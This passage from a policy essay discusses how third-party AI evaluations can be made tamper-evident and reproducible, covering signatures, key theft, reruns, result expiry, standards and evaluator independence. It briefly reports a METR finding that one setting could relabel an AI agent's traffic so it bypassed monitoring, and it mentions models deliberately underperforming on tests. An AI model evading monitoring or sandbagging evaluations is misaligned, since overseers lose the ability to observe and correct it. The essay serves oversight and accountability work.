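Anyone who steals the evaluator's signing key can sign false records. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can give keys to three people on separate devices and require any two of them to sign. A thief with one device then can't forge a record, and the evaluator can keep working if someone loses a device. Two employees could still collude, so an evaluator that wants to guard against its own staff should also require an outsider's signature on every record.

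Suppose a thief copies enough keys on 1 March and the evaluator finds out on 10 March. The evaluator logs a notice that cancels the keys, signed with a backup key it announced in advance. Records from before 1 March remain credible because the thief can't insert entries into the log's past. Readers should doubt any record from 1 to 10 March until the evaluator and the second party have confirmed it from their own files. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the doubtful period starts on the last date the keys were known to be safe.

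An evaluator could also falsely report a theft to disown an embarrassing result. This is difficult if the developer has countersigned the record and the second party has signed its own recomputation, because both signatures cover the same files.

Some of the 12 harmful answers may contain working instructions for a poison. Nobody can check the grades if the evaluator destroys these answers, but keeping them creates a risk of theft. Apollo Research limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. The evaluator can also encrypt the answers, split the decryption key with an outside custodian, and let reviewers read the answers only on a computer with no network connection.

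The evaluator should keep the answers until the result has expired and the time for disputes has passed. It can then destroy them and log a signed statement that it has done so. After that, readers have to rely on the second party's signed review of the grades.

The developer shouldn't be the sole custodian. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on rules for storing, deleting and escrowing evaluators' notes, but warn that too much developer control could undermine the evaluator's independence. They also note that a court may order disclosure, so the contract should specify how each side will respond.

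### When a rerun disagrees

Suppose another evaluator repeats the whole test and finds 21 harmful answers instead of 12. The two evaluators should start with the cheapest explanations:

1. They verify both records and recompute both scores.
2. They compare the endpoint checks from the two dates to see whether the service changed.
3. They give both sets of answers to a third grader, mixed together and without dates.
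4. If the gap remains, they pay for a larger rerun.

If the third grader finds 16 harmful answers in one set and 17 in the other, the original graders caused most of the gap.

Two runs can also support different conclusions without contradicting each other. The second score, 4.2%, has a 95% interval that extends to 6.3%, so the second run alone doesn't support the claim of fewer than 5% harmful answers. Together the runs gave 33 harmful answers in 1,000. If they count as independent, the combined interval ends at 4.6%, which supports the claim, though this interval is probably too narrow because both runs used the same requests. The plan should specify in advance how to combine reruns, since either side could otherwise choose the method that suits it.

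If the developer has retired the endpoint, the second party can't repeat the test unless a trusted holder has the weights. The agreement could require the developer to keep the version available to the second party for 90 days after publication. If the developer withdraws it sooner, an unfavourable result should stand and a favourable one should be labelled "unconfirmed", so that the developer gains nothing by switching off the model to avoid a retest.

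Someone also has to settle disputes. Under Transluce's agreement, disagreements about access or redactions go to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the board's committee. That process may work for access, but a disputed score needs a judge from outside the company being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking especially serious, unresolved concerns to a government body.

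### Expiry and correction

A system that passed a test last month may behave differently today, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Chauvin and colleagues' figure of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year implies about a 19% chance of a change within three months and 35% within six. Three months is therefore a reasonable default lifetime for an evaluation result, or sooner if the developer announces a change. This period also matches the quarterly public reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments.

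An evaluator corrects or withdraws a result by adding a new log entry. SecureBio already publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its opinion, and it promises a time-stamped list of changes to its practices. Websites that display scores should check the log for later entries, because otherwise a reader may never see the correction.

### Standards and law

| Document | Records | Reproducibility | Signatures |
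|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 conditions | Public methods, findings and evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Full logs, with the model version, provider, code version and settings | A stated aim | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Original data, with dates, names and tracked changes | Enough detail to repeat the test under similar conditions | A named person authorises the report; no cryptographic signature |
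| EU code of practice | Developers report on their evaluations to the EU's AI Office | Required | Not mentioned |

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, comes closest to a chain of custody. Laboratories must record observations when they make them and keep the original data when someone amends it. They must also estimate measurement uncertainty and check their work, for example by comparing results with other laboratories. An AI evaluator could adopt these practices immediately. But a laboratory normally holds the sample it tests, whereas a closed model stays under the control of its developer, who can change it between tests.

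The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and to document their adversarial testing. It also allows the European Commission to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These provisions don't require a signed or hashed record.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to Apollo Research (2026), the code requires high scientific rigour, reproducible evaluations, qualified and independent outside evaluators, and measures against models that deliberately underperform. A logged plan and full transcripts would make reproducibility much easier to check.

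The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says a lack of technical standards can lead assessors to design their research inconsistently. An accreditation scheme could impose common rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the system through fees from companies that opt in. The clearinghouse's accreditation standards would be a natural place to require logged plans and signed records.

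Assigning auditors would also address a problem that signatures can't fix. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed rules can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. If a clearinghouse chose the auditors, a developer couldn't reward a favorable evaluation by inviting the auditor back. A company could still offer the auditor's staff jobs, so Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before evaluators join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They acknowledge that these limits could make evaluators harder to recruit.

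The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Signed records wouldn't have fixed that, so someone other than the developer should have a say in the scope of a safety test.

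### Interviews and documents

Assessments of a company's practices produce evidence that doesn't fit into a score. METR found, for example, that changing one setting could relabel an AI agent's traffic at Anthropic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining tests of a developer's systems with interviews and internal documents, because each can reveal errors or gaps in the others.

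An evaluator can hash each document on receipt and ask the developer to sign a list of everything it handed over. Neither step shows that the documents are accurate or that the developer left nothing out. Nobody can rerun an interview, but the evaluator and the employee can both sign the notes afterward. Employees may be less candid if they expect to sign a record, so the evaluator should also offer confidential conversations.

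A stricter rule applies in OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, which will have six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

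This gives readers a company statement to hold OpenAI to, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of the report when no other evidence exists. If the agreement allowed it, Apollo could log a salted hash of its notes on the day of each interview. In a later dispute, Apollo could show the board's committee that the notes existed by that day.

### Cost, delay and secrecy

Signing and logging cost very little, even for small evaluators who may object that they can't afford eleven steps. Checking grades takes about five hours if the second party reads the 12 harmful answers and 50 others at five minutes each. Negotiating contracts probably costs more, and Charnock and colleagues suggest using templates. An evaluator with almost no money should at least log its plan and keep every raw response, because it can't recreate either afterwards. Others can do the recomputation and retest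 later.

Delay is a more serious objection when a test finds an urgent danger. In that case, the evaluator shouldn't wait for the second party. It can publish as soon as it has signed the record, label the result "not yet retested", and add the recomputation and retest to the log when they are ready.

Developers may also fear that evaluators will expose trade secrets or misconduct. Restricted packages and visible redactions can protect trade secrets while showing that something was withheld. They do much less to reassure a developer that fears an unfavourable finding, and it may refuse a voluntary assessment. Legal requirements make refusal harder. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety rules.
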